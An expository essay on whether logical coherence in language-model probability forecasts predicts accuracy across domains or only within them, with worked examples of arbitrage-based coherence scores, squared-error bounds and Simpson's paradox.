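# Does Logical Coherence in an AI System Predict Accuracy Across Domains or Only Within Them?

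## Coherence, accuracy and domains

In the study of judgment, a single person's or system's answers are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of logic, probability or rational choice, whether or not they are true. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 30% is coherent on that pair of questions. If they put the chance of no rain at 50% instead, they are incoherent, and an observer can tell without waiting for the weather. This makes coherence attractive to researchers who assess language models, because people increasingly ask these models about matters that nobody can yet settle. It is still unclear how strongly coherence indicates anything else, and in particular whether coherence on one subject is a sign of accuracy on another.

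Suppose a model has passed every coherence check its testers could devise on election forecasts. A coherence check is a set of logically related questions whose answers must satisfy a known rule, such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that fails by giving the Democratic and Republican parties a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. A planning office now wants to use the model to estimate the damage that climate change will do to a stretch of coast over the next thirty years. Nobody can grade those estimates for decades, and Paleka and colleagues point out that such long-range questions matter a great deal for decisions.

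The planners' reasoning contains two steps, one from coherence to accuracy and one from elections to climate. Either can fail without the other.

### Coherence and correspondence

Accuracy is the agreement of answers with the facts. Psychologists call it correspondence, following Kenneth Hammond, who used the distinction between correspondence and coherence to organize research in his field. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes Hammond's 1996 account of the distinction. Correspondence researchers ask whether a judgment is empirically right and seldom ask whether the process behind it was rational. Coherence researchers ask whether a person's judgments are internally consistent, and they may have no way to test accuracy, even in principle. Hammond argued that people tend to look irrational when judged by coherence and well adapted when judged by correspondence.

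Later authors used both words more broadly. *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015) found "coherence" used for the fit between a judgment and any formal model, and "correspondence" for speed, economy of effort and even evolutionary fitness. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) separates agreement among one person's own judgments from agreement between those judgments and norms that other people accept, such as Bayes' theorem. The planners need the narrow sense of coherence, agreement among the system's own answers, because they lack an answer key, and a word problem with a computed solution already has one.

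Coherent answers can be badly wrong. Dunwoody takes an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron: a person who gives a coin a 0.90 chance of heads and a 0.10 chance of tails is consistent but mistaken about the coin. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a more extreme case in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No further question will expose an inconsistency in that forecaster's answers. Other bad forecasters are easier to catch. Paleka and colleagues observe that a model that answers 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks, including the one on negation. It fails when asked for P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B), because the first two multiply to 0.25 and the model's answer for the third is 0.5.

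A coherence result applies only to the questions asked, the checks run and the kind of prompt used. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as arbitrage profit, the sure gain a bettor could make against the stated probabilities, which can only rise or stay the same as questions are added. They also caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything that deserves to be called belief.

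Incoherent answers can be partly right. A person who gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads and a 0.6 chance of tails has contradicted himself but is exactly right about heads. Dunwoody cites a study by Adam and Reyna in which experts estimated the risks of sexually transmitted infections. Some of the experts' judgments were close to the facts, while others contained large coherence errors. Dunwoody suggests treating coherence and accuracy as separate dimensions, so that a judge may score high on both, one or neither.

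### Repeat stability

Coherence is often confused with repeat stability, a weaker property that means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. The confusion comes partly from the word "consistency". *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed six years of research and found no agreed definition of the term; some authors use it to mean freedom from logical contradiction, and others to mean giving the same answer to paraphrased questions. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes giving similar judgments in comparable cases as a "silver standard", for use when neither coherence nor correspondence is available.

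A model can be stable but incoherent, for example by always giving a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found a milder form of this in a current system. Potash asked seven models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probabilities of the parts from which it can be calculated. The residual is the gap between the direct answer and the one implied by the parts. For a subset of items, Potash asked every question in three wordings to separate the part of the residual that changes with wording from the part that persists. DeepSeek V4-Pro varied second least with wording, yet 44% of the variance in its residual was persistent, the largest share of the seven. Its direct answers nearly matched the implied ones on most items but were consistently off on a few.

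Two other models in the same test had equal average residuals for different reasons. GLM 5.3's residuals scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would cancel much of them out. Gemini 3.8 Flash's residuals varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so repeating the questions would not bring them to zero. Getting the same answer to one climate question ten times would show planners that the model is stable, but not that it is coherent or accurate.

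### What counts as a domain

A domain is a family of questions that share subject matter or task form, such as game theory, medicine or stock returns. Researchers set the boundaries to suit their tests. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports incoherence scores for nine models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. An average across the three domains would hide how much less coherent Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was in game theory. It scored 1.04 there and 0.44 in each of the other two, where a higher score means more incoherence.

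An election resolves within months, has a handful of possible outcomes and resembles many past elections. A thirty-year climate damage estimate is a sum of money that depends on emissions, sea level, construction and policy, and it has no close precedent. The planners are therefore generalizing between domains that differ widely, even compared with those in research on several domains.

### Answers, domains and models

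"Coherence predicts accuracy" can mean three different things, depending on what the researcher compared.

Potash compared answers within each of the seven models to test whether the answers on which a model contradicts itself are also the ones it gets wrong. Larger residuals went with larger errors in all seven, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 (1 would mean that the two orders agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated). This result is useful to someone deciding which of a model's answers to double-check.

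A within-model comparison of domains tests whether a model is more accurate in the domains where its average coherence is higher. For example, it could test whether a model that is more coherent in game theory than in medicine is also more accurate in game theory. The result can help people decide where to use a model they already have.

A between-model comparison tests whether more coherent models are also more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the same 14 questions about next-day stock returns, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They ranked the models on coherence, measured by arbitrage profit, and on accuracy, measured by Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes). The two rankings correlated at 0.91. That is strong evidence for a buyer choosing among the 15 for work on stock returns. It does not apply to the planners, who have already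 chosen a model, because coherence and accuracy can be correlated across models without being correlated within any one of them. The invented numbers below show how this can happen. Each cell gives the percentage of coherence checks passed, then the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Elections | Medicine | Stock returns | Game theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 50 | 50 / 60 | 40 / 50 | 40 / 60 | 45 / 55 |
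| B | 60 / 75 | 70 / 65 | 70 / 75 | 60 / 65 | 65 / 70 |
| C | 90 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 90 / 90 | 80 / 90 | 85 / 85 |

Average coherence and average accuracy rise together from model A to model C, with a perfect correlation. The correlation is about 0.89 across all twelve cells, but exactly zero within any single model's row. A buyer can therefore find the most accurate model by picking the most coherent one, but a user of model C can't use coherence to tell which domains to rely on it for. C passes 90% of the coherence checks on elections and 80% on medicine, and is right 80% of the time on both.

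The stronger version of this, in which the sign of the correlation reverses, is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) collects examples from psychology. People who work faster also tend to be more accurate, yet each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Coffee could make everyone who drinks it more neurotic even if heavy coffee drinkers were calmer than other people.

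*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) reports a real case in language models. The study trained three models to recognise names in one African language and tested them in another, to see whether a model did better when its internal representations of the two languages were more alike. Across all 396 combinations of model and languages, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.18. Within each model it was positive, between 0.37 and 0.60. The overall correlation was negative because the model with the highest average similarity performed worst at the task. The study didn't measure coherence, but pooling results from different models could hide a correlation between coherence and accuracy in the same way.

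### Three candidate patterns

Coherence might be a general trait that a reasoner carries from subject to subject and that helps it to be right in all of them. Some evidence from people supports this. Mellers and colleagues found that unusually accurate forecasters of world politics did at least as well as others on unrelated tests of coherence, though most earlier studies had found only a loose connection between coherence and accuracy. If language models resemble these forecasters, a model's coherence on questions about elections is evidence of its accuracy on questions about climate.

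Alternatively, coherence might be local. A model that has learned a subject well has consistent facts and probabilities in that subject, but may be less consistent in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trouble with game theory fits this pattern, as do Potash's data on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its mean residual was equivalent to about 2 percentage points (for a probability near one half) when it diagnosed faults from verbal descriptions, and about 15 points when it judged claims made up of several linked sub-claims. However, the local pattern also requires accuracy to be lower where coherence is lower, and a harder task could lower both at once.

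It is also possible that coherence does not itself affect accuracy, and that both follow from general capability. Larger and better-trained models would then be more coherent and more accurate, much as taller children have larger vocabularies because they are older. Models that score well on one standard test do tend to score well on others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, obtained 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. That factor may be becoming less dominant. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer's figure fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, although the later group contained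 only four models. Krakauer adds that such a factor could arise without any common ability, either because models share training text or because later models are better at everything.

Paleka and colleagues found that coherent forecasters tend to be accurate, but they concede that general capability explains part of this relationship. Forecasting error had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with error on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, on their two sets of questions. It correlated more strongly with their overall coherence scores, at 0.49 to 0.66 on the first set and 0.62 to 0.85 on the second. Either coherence carries some information about accuracy that capability does not, or a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of the capability that forecasting needs.

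The patterns could occur together. A correlation between models cannot separate the trait from general capability, because either would make coherence in one domain go with accuracy in another. Researchers could separate the two by comparing equally capable models or by training a model only for coherence.

| Pattern | Domains of one model | Coherence in one domain and accuracy in another, across models | The same, among equally capable models | Training for coherence in one domain |
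|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trait | Coherence similar in all | Positive correlation | Positive correlation | Accuracy rises in other domains too |
| Local to a domain | Coherence uneven, highest where accuracy is highest | Little or no correlation | Little or no correlation | Accuracy rises in that domain at most |
| General capability | No link between a domain's coherence and its accuracy, beyond what difficulty produces | Positive correlation | No correlation | Accuracy stays where it was |

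## How coherence is scored without an answer key

Telling these patterns apart requires a measure of coherence that works in any domain, including those where nobody knows the right answers. Researchers have several such measures, most of which involve asking a model a set of questions whose answers constrain one another, each in a separate conversation so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. When Andrews and Sarkar instead put all 14 of their questions about a stock into one prompt, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, the open model they used for most of their experiments, fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Most users ask their questions one at a time, so separate queries are closer to ordinary use.

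### Ten rules and a market

Paleka and colleagues collected questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had GPT-4o combine them into compound questions, and checked the forecasts against ten rules. The table below lists each rule, whether a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, and how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke it on questions from forecasting sites.

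| Rule | What the answers must satisfy | Always 0.5 | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes | 58% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | passes | 56% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B | passes | 27% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | passes | 65% |
| And | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | passes | 24% |
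| Or | the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | passes | 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | fails | 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | fails | 41% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | fails | 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) | passes | 47% |

Paleka and colleagues measure how badly a set of answers breaks a rule by treating the answers as prices in a market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where log is the natural logarithm and a negative result is a loss. The score is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee. If the answers obey the rule, the trader can't guarantee a profit and the score is zero.

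For negation the best trade has an exact solution:

V = −2 log( √(P(A) × (1 − P(not A))) + √((1 − P(A)) × P(not A)) )

If a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5 and not-A a probability of 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The trader earns this profit whether or not A happens by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If A happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first move and gains 0.1166 on the second. If A does not happen, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second.

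Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. A combined 101% scores only about 0.0001. They allow small contradictions because a model that says 48% on one run and 50% on the next is still usable. They also report a second score, which divides the size of the contradiction by the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by running 400 simulations of the world. They set its threshold so that roughly the same answers fail.

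A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes seven rules under the conditions Paleka and colleagues set, though they name only three of the seven. It fails the conditional rule, where it scores 0.069. A test made up only of negations and paraphrases would not catch it.

### All the rules at once

Andrews and Sarkar test all the answers together, because checking one rule at a time can miss a contradiction that involves many answers. They divide the next day's return on a stock into four bins, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and ask for the probability of each of the 14 events that the bins can form: four single bins, six pairs and four triples. They then use a linear program, which finds the best solution under linear constraints, to find the most profitable combination of bets. Unlike in Paleka and colleagues' market, the prices stay fixed, and the bettor may stake one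 unit in total. A bet of size b on an event with stated probability p costs b × p and returns b if the event happens. The bettor can also take the other side.

In one case the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow bin and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the narrow bets pays a third of a unit, which covers what the bettor owes on the wide one. Otherwise, no bet pays anything. Either way, the bettor keeps the price difference, (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.0111 per unit staked.

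The sure profit also measures how far the model's answers are from the nearest coherent forecast. It always equals the smallest possible maximum change to any one answer that makes the whole set coherent. Here, raising the two narrow bins by 0.0111 each and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes them agree, at 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056 with rounding. Smaller changes would not be enough, because three answers that each move by less than 0.0111 cannot close a gap of 0.0334.

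A score of zero means that at least one probability distribution fits all the answers, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model that scores zero cannot fail any further coherence test on the same answers. The method also works long before the outcome is known. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, the average sure profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, respectively.

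### Separating noise from incoherence

Both of these scores mix incoherence with random variation from one query to the next, which Potash separates. His test uses the law of total probability, which is the expected-evidence rule extended to any number of possibilities:

P(X) = sum over all z of P(z) × P(X given z)

Here z is something the model must infer, such as whether a news source is careful. In one of Potash's items, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives the track records of some of them. The correct probability that a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model has to supply all five numbers, and Potash uses the correct values only to measure accuracy.

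Potash defines the residual as the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other four, and measures it in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the other four answers implied 0.307 and the direct answer was 0.35, the residual would be about 0.20. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from about 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 2.5 percentage points.

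The three wordings that Potash uses to isolate the noise begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose one model's residuals on an item are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and another's are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Both vary by the same amount, with a sample variance of 0.09, but the first model's residuals average 0.3 and the second's average zero. An average of three readings still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts 0.03 from the squared average. This leaves 0.06 for the first model, and the square root, 0.24, is its persistent residual. The second model's result is negative, which counts as zero. (The real calculation averages over all the items before taking the square root.)

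The persistent part consists of a lean that all items share and a spread from item to item. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers averaged 0.14 higher than its answers on the parts implied, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's averaged 0.11 lower. In six of the seven models, however, the lean made up at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would leave most of the incoherence. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 83 cases per model. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's persistent residual was 0.00, but its 95% interval reached 0.14.

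### A model judging its own output

Many subjects are hard to test with probabilities, so a tester can instead ask a model to produce something and then, in a separate query, to judge it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports twelve such tests on ten models, using 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks. In one test, the model writes an unusual example of a concept and later says whether the text is a valid example. In another, it gives a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation and must later recognise that the explanation is wrong. In a third, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to answer it.

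The raw score is the percentage of cases in which the two steps agree. A model that guessed would agree half the time on a yes-or-no test but only a fifth of the time on a question with five options, so Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 60% becomes 0.20 on a yes-or-no test and 0.50 on a five-option question, on a scale where 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect agreement. But in the probability scores, 0 is the best result. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper with Mancoridis as first author, doubled the rate of disagreement, so 0 meant no disagreement and 1 meant chance. The models it tested scored from 0.02 to 0.64.

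The correction assumes that a model that doesn't understand the concept would answer "yes" and "no" equally often. In all ten yes-or-no tests, the consistent answer is "yes", because even for invalid examples the question is whether the text is an *invalid* example. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score a perfect 1 on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated a tendency to answer "yes" from real consistency.

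They also discarded about 15% of items before scoring because the model could not name a single concept behind the question, and another 13% because it got the original multiple-choice question wrong or the grading failed. The second filter makes it harder to relate coherence to accuracy, since it removes many of the questions the model gets wrong. It will also remove more of them in a domain the model knows badly.

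### Choices instead of probabilities

Economists test the coherence of people's choices by giving them a budget and varying the prices. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods with random prices. The pair of goods was either two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

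Suppose that meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2, and the model spends its whole budget of 100 points on 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. In the next round the prices are reversed, and it spends the same budget on 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. In each round the model could have bought the other bundle for only 80 points, so its two choices imply opposite preferences. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that involve more than two choices. Choices that satisfy GARP fit at least one consistent set of preferences.

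The cost-efficiency index measures how severe the violations are. It is the largest fraction by which the budgets can be multiplied, when working out what the model could have bought, without producing a contradiction. In the example it is 0.8, because with a budget below 80 points the model could not have bought either bundle in place of the other. A value of 1 normally means full coherence, but Andrews notes that the index can reach 1 despite a violation if an alternative costs exactly the whole budget. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this.

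GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people's in a parallel experiment. It fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and when they offered eleven fixed bundles instead of a free choice. Andrews points out that with two goods and few budgets, a model has relatively little opportunity to contradict itself. A model that put 50 points into each good every time would get a perfect score. Unlike the score of the forecaster that always answers 0.5, this one would be warranted, because equal spending is a consistent preference. However, a preference for tomatoes is neither true nor false, so a model's score on these choices can't be compared with its accuracy on the same questions.

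### Comparing scores across domains

If a model scores as more coherent on elections than on climate, the difference may come from the questions rather than the model. The number of questions alone can produce a difference, because the linear program outputs the worst contradiction among the model's answers.

Even when the number of questions is fixed, the score depends on how they are linked. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two stocks. In the linked sets, four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the other answers. In the dispersed sets, the joint probabilities belonged to different sums, and each sum was missing some of its terms. Incoherence was higher by 0.0010 in the linked sets, and by 0.0021 in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks. For comparison, GPT-OSS-120B's average incoherence on the basic one-day questions was 0.0021. The choice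 of rules also affects the score in Paleka and colleagues' test, where o1-mini failed 24% of the "and" checks and 65% of the "and-or" checks.

Another difficulty is that the scores give conflicting results for probabilities near 0 or 1. The next table applies three scores to four pairs of answers that break the negation rule. The log-odds gap compares P(A) with 1 − P(not A) on the same scale as Potash's residual.

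| P(A) | P(not A) | Sure profit per unit staked | Log-market profit | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.0102 | 0.41 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.0571 | 2.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 0.70 |

The last pair is typical of rare events such as extreme floods. The model put the same chance at both 2% and 1%, which could double or halve an estimate of expected damage. This pair's log-odds gap is larger than the second pair's, but its sure profit is only a tenth as large, and it would pass Paleka and colleagues' threshold. A domain full of rare events can therefore look more coherent than election forecasting on one score and less coherent on another. Potash limits the problem by raising answers below 0.01 to 0.01, lowering answers above 0.99 to 0.99, and using only items whose true probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9.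 Selecting items this way is harder where nobody knows the true probabilities.

Rounding matters more for rare events too. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for a sure profit of at most 0.00005. Rounding to whole percentages would raise that limit to 0.005, more than twice GPT-OSS-120B's average. In log-odds, rounding 1.4% down to 1% creates a gap of 0.34, larger than the average residual for six of Potash's seven models.

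The prompt can also change the score. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when they added a news headline about the company or the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Some irrelevant remarks raised its incoherence tenfold. Questions about climate damage probably need more background than questions about an election, and the extra text alone could lower coherence. Compound questions in ordinary language carry a further risk, because a sensible forecaster will appear to contradict itself if the fine print of "not A" differs slightly from the opposite of A. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to screen for such mismatches, while Andrews and Sarkar's bins rule them out by design.

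Finally, some tests are too easy to reveal differences between domains. All seven of Potash's models gave probabilities for the possible states that added up to almost exactly 1, and all had residuals near zero on the synthetic problems that stated every number and needed only a calculation. Differences among the models appeared on harder items. Scoring a forecaster that always answers 0.5 would be one way to see how demanding a set of questions is. If the set contains only events and their opposites, a bettor can make no sure profit against this forecaster. On Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions, the sure profit is 0.25, because the bettor can sell a quarter of a unit of each of the four bins for 0.5 in total and will have to pay out only 0.25. The least coherent of their 15 models, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199 on those questions, not much better than the forecaster that always answers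 0.5.

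## What incoherence proves about error, and where the proof stops

A set of incoherent answers must contain some error, and mathematicians have proved the minimum amount. The proof doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it applies even to forecasts of coastal damage thirty years from now. But it covers only logically related questions, and questions about elections are not logically related to questions about coastal damage.

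### From bets to squared error

By de Finetti's theorem, as Andrews states it, a bettor can guarantee a profit against a forecaster if and only if the forecaster's answers are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution fits them all. If some distribution does fit, every bet has an average profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every outcome. An incoherent forecaster might give both A and not-A a probability of 0.6. The bettor can then sell the forecaster a bet on each that pays 1 if it wins, collect 1.2 in total, and pay out 1 whichever happens, for a profit of 0.2.

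The step from money to accuracy uses geometry. We can write each possible outcome as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per question. For A and not-A, the only possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). De Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. Here, those averages form the straight line between the two points. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5).

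If A happens, the squared error of the original forecast is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A does not happen, the two terms swap and the total is still 0.52. The corrected forecast has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The difference of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.1² + 0.1². This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the path from the original forecast to the nearest point on the line meets the line at a right angle. The Brier score, which is the mean of the two squared errors, falls from 0.26 to 0.25.

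Sometimes the correction reduces error by more than the squared distance. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) considers a forecaster who gives one event a probability of 0.95 and a second event 0.55, although the first cannot happen without the second. The nearest coherent forecast gives both events 0.75, at a squared distance of 0.08 from the original.

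| What happens | Squared error of 0.95 and 0.55 | Squared error of 0.75 and 0.75 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only the second | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

Predd and colleagues proved that under every continuous proper scoring rule, not only squared error, each incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Under squared error, for example, someone who believes an event has a 0.60 chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.60 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65.

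In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) derive from this work a general lower limit on the size of the improvement. The gain is at least the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, provided that distance is measured by the scoring rule itself. With the logarithmic rule, that distance is the profit in Paleka and colleagues' market.

But different scoring rules can lead to different corrections. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.20 to a flood and 0.99 to no flood, which implies a flood probability of 0.01. Under squared error, the corrected probability of a flood is 0.105, halfway between 0.20 and 0.01. Under the logarithmic rule, it is about 0.048, which comes from averaging the log-odds instead. Each correction is guaranteed to score better than the original under its own rule, but the theorem gives no reason to think that either is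 close to the true risk.

Philosophers took an interest in the accuracy result because the betting argument had not persuaded some of them. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected that a sure loss of money has no bearing on whether the person's beliefs are true. Joyce replied in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) that incoherent beliefs have a defect apart from losing money, since some coherent set would be closer to the truth however the world turned out. He later conceded in *Accuracy and Coherence* that some of his conditions on measures of accuracy were poorly justified and that the argument could work with weaker ones.

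### How much error, and in which answer

The guaranteed improvement is often tiny. GPT-OSS-120B's average sure profit on Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions was 0.0021. No answer has to move further than that to make the answers coherent, so the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.0021², or about 0.000004 per question. The lowest Brier score among the 15 models was 0.1966, so nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's squared error remains after the correction. Some of that error would remain for any forecaster, because stock returns are hard to predict, but a coherence check cannot separate the unavoidable part from the model's mistakes.

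The improvement is larger for a forecaster that answers 0.5 to all 14 questions. The nearest coherent forecast gives each of the four bins 0.25, each pair 0.50 and each triple 0.75. Switching to it lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.214, whatever the stock does. The new score is still close to the worst among the 15 models, 0.2157.

The theorem guarantees an improvement for the whole set of answers, but not for each answer. For the person who gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads and a 0.6 chance of tails, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 and 0.55. Switching to it raises the expected squared error of the heads answer, which was already correct, from 0.25 to 0.2525. The error of the tails answer falls from 0.26 to 0.2525, so the total error falls by 0.005.

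A simpler argument, which Potash applies to the residual, gives a lower limit on error for a single event. By the triangle inequality, the gap between two numbers cannot exceed the sum of their distances from any third number. With the correct probability as the third number,

residual ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied answer

where all three are absolute differences in log-odds. The correct probability for Potash's textile plant was 0.307. Suppose that a model answered 0.50 directly and that its answers about the parts implied 0.30. The residual is 0.85, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong by 0.42 or more. An observer can work this out without knowing the correct value. In this case the direct answer is off by 0.81 and the implied answer by only 0.03, but if the correct probability had been 0.50, the implied answer would have been the bad one.

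Models differ in which answer tends to be less accurate. Potash found that when Gemini 3.8 Flash's residual was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer was better on average, with an error of 0.89 against 1.41 for the implied answer. Potash also notes that part of the correlation between residuals and errors follows from the inequality itself, since a large residual requires a large error somewhere.

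### Coherence proves no accuracy

The inequality sets a minimum for error but no maximum. If the model had given the textile plant a 0.60 chance of closing and its other answers had also implied 0.60, the residual would have been zero, yet both answers would have been off by 1.22, more than any error in the incoherent example.

In the geometrical picture, every possible outcome is itself a coherent forecast, including the outcomes that do not occur. A forecaster who is certain that A will not happen is therefore coherent. If A then happens, the squared error on A and not-A is 2, the worst possible score, while the incoherent forecaster who gave 0.6 to both scores 0.52. Reducing a contradiction doesn't necessarily reduce the error either. A forecaster who gives A 0.05 and not-A 0.96 is only slightly incoherent, but has a squared error of 1.82 if A happens.

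We also cannot use logic alone to rank two coherent forecasters. Predd and colleagues proved that if a forecast is coherent, every other forecast scores worse than it in at least one possible outcome. So if two different forecasts are both coherent, each beats the other in some possible outcome. Even a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% would have the best score if they did. An observer needs some evidence about stock prices to prefer a more sensible forecast.

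### Questions with no logical link

Two families of questions are logically unlinked if every possible set of answers to one could be true together with every possible set of answers to the other. "Will this party win the election?" and "Will climate damage to this coast exceed $1 billion by 2056?" are unlinked, because all four combinations of answers are possible. Any coherent forecasts on one unlinked family remain coherent when combined with any coherent forecasts on the other.

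Suppose a model assigns a 0.55 probability to the party winning and a 0.90 probability to damage above $1 billion. Multiplying the probabilities gives a joint distribution, which completes the proof.

| | Damage above $1 billion | Damage of $1 billion or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party wins | 0.495 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| Party loses | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |

The totals match the model's answers, so a probability distribution fits all of them and the set is coherent. If the model had put the chance of such damage at 0.02, the cells in the first column would have been 0.011 and 0.009, and the totals would still have matched. The same multiplication works for a thousand election questions and a thousand climate questions, provided each set is coherent. Each set then has a distribution over its own outcomes, and the product of the two distributions reproduces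 both sets of forecasts. The multiplication treats elections and damage as statistically independent, but nobody has to believe that they are, because coherence requires only that at least one distribution fits.

A model can therefore be perfectly coherent, or even perfectly accurate, about elections and still make any coherent forecast about climate, however absurd. The measures of incoherence reflect this separation. Andrews and Sarkar note that when they pooled the separate questions about two stocks, the sure profit was the larger of the two stocks' profits. With squared error, the squared distances add up, and finding the nearest coherent forecast means correcting each family of questions separately. Repairing every contradiction in a model's election forecasts would leave its climate estimates unchanged.

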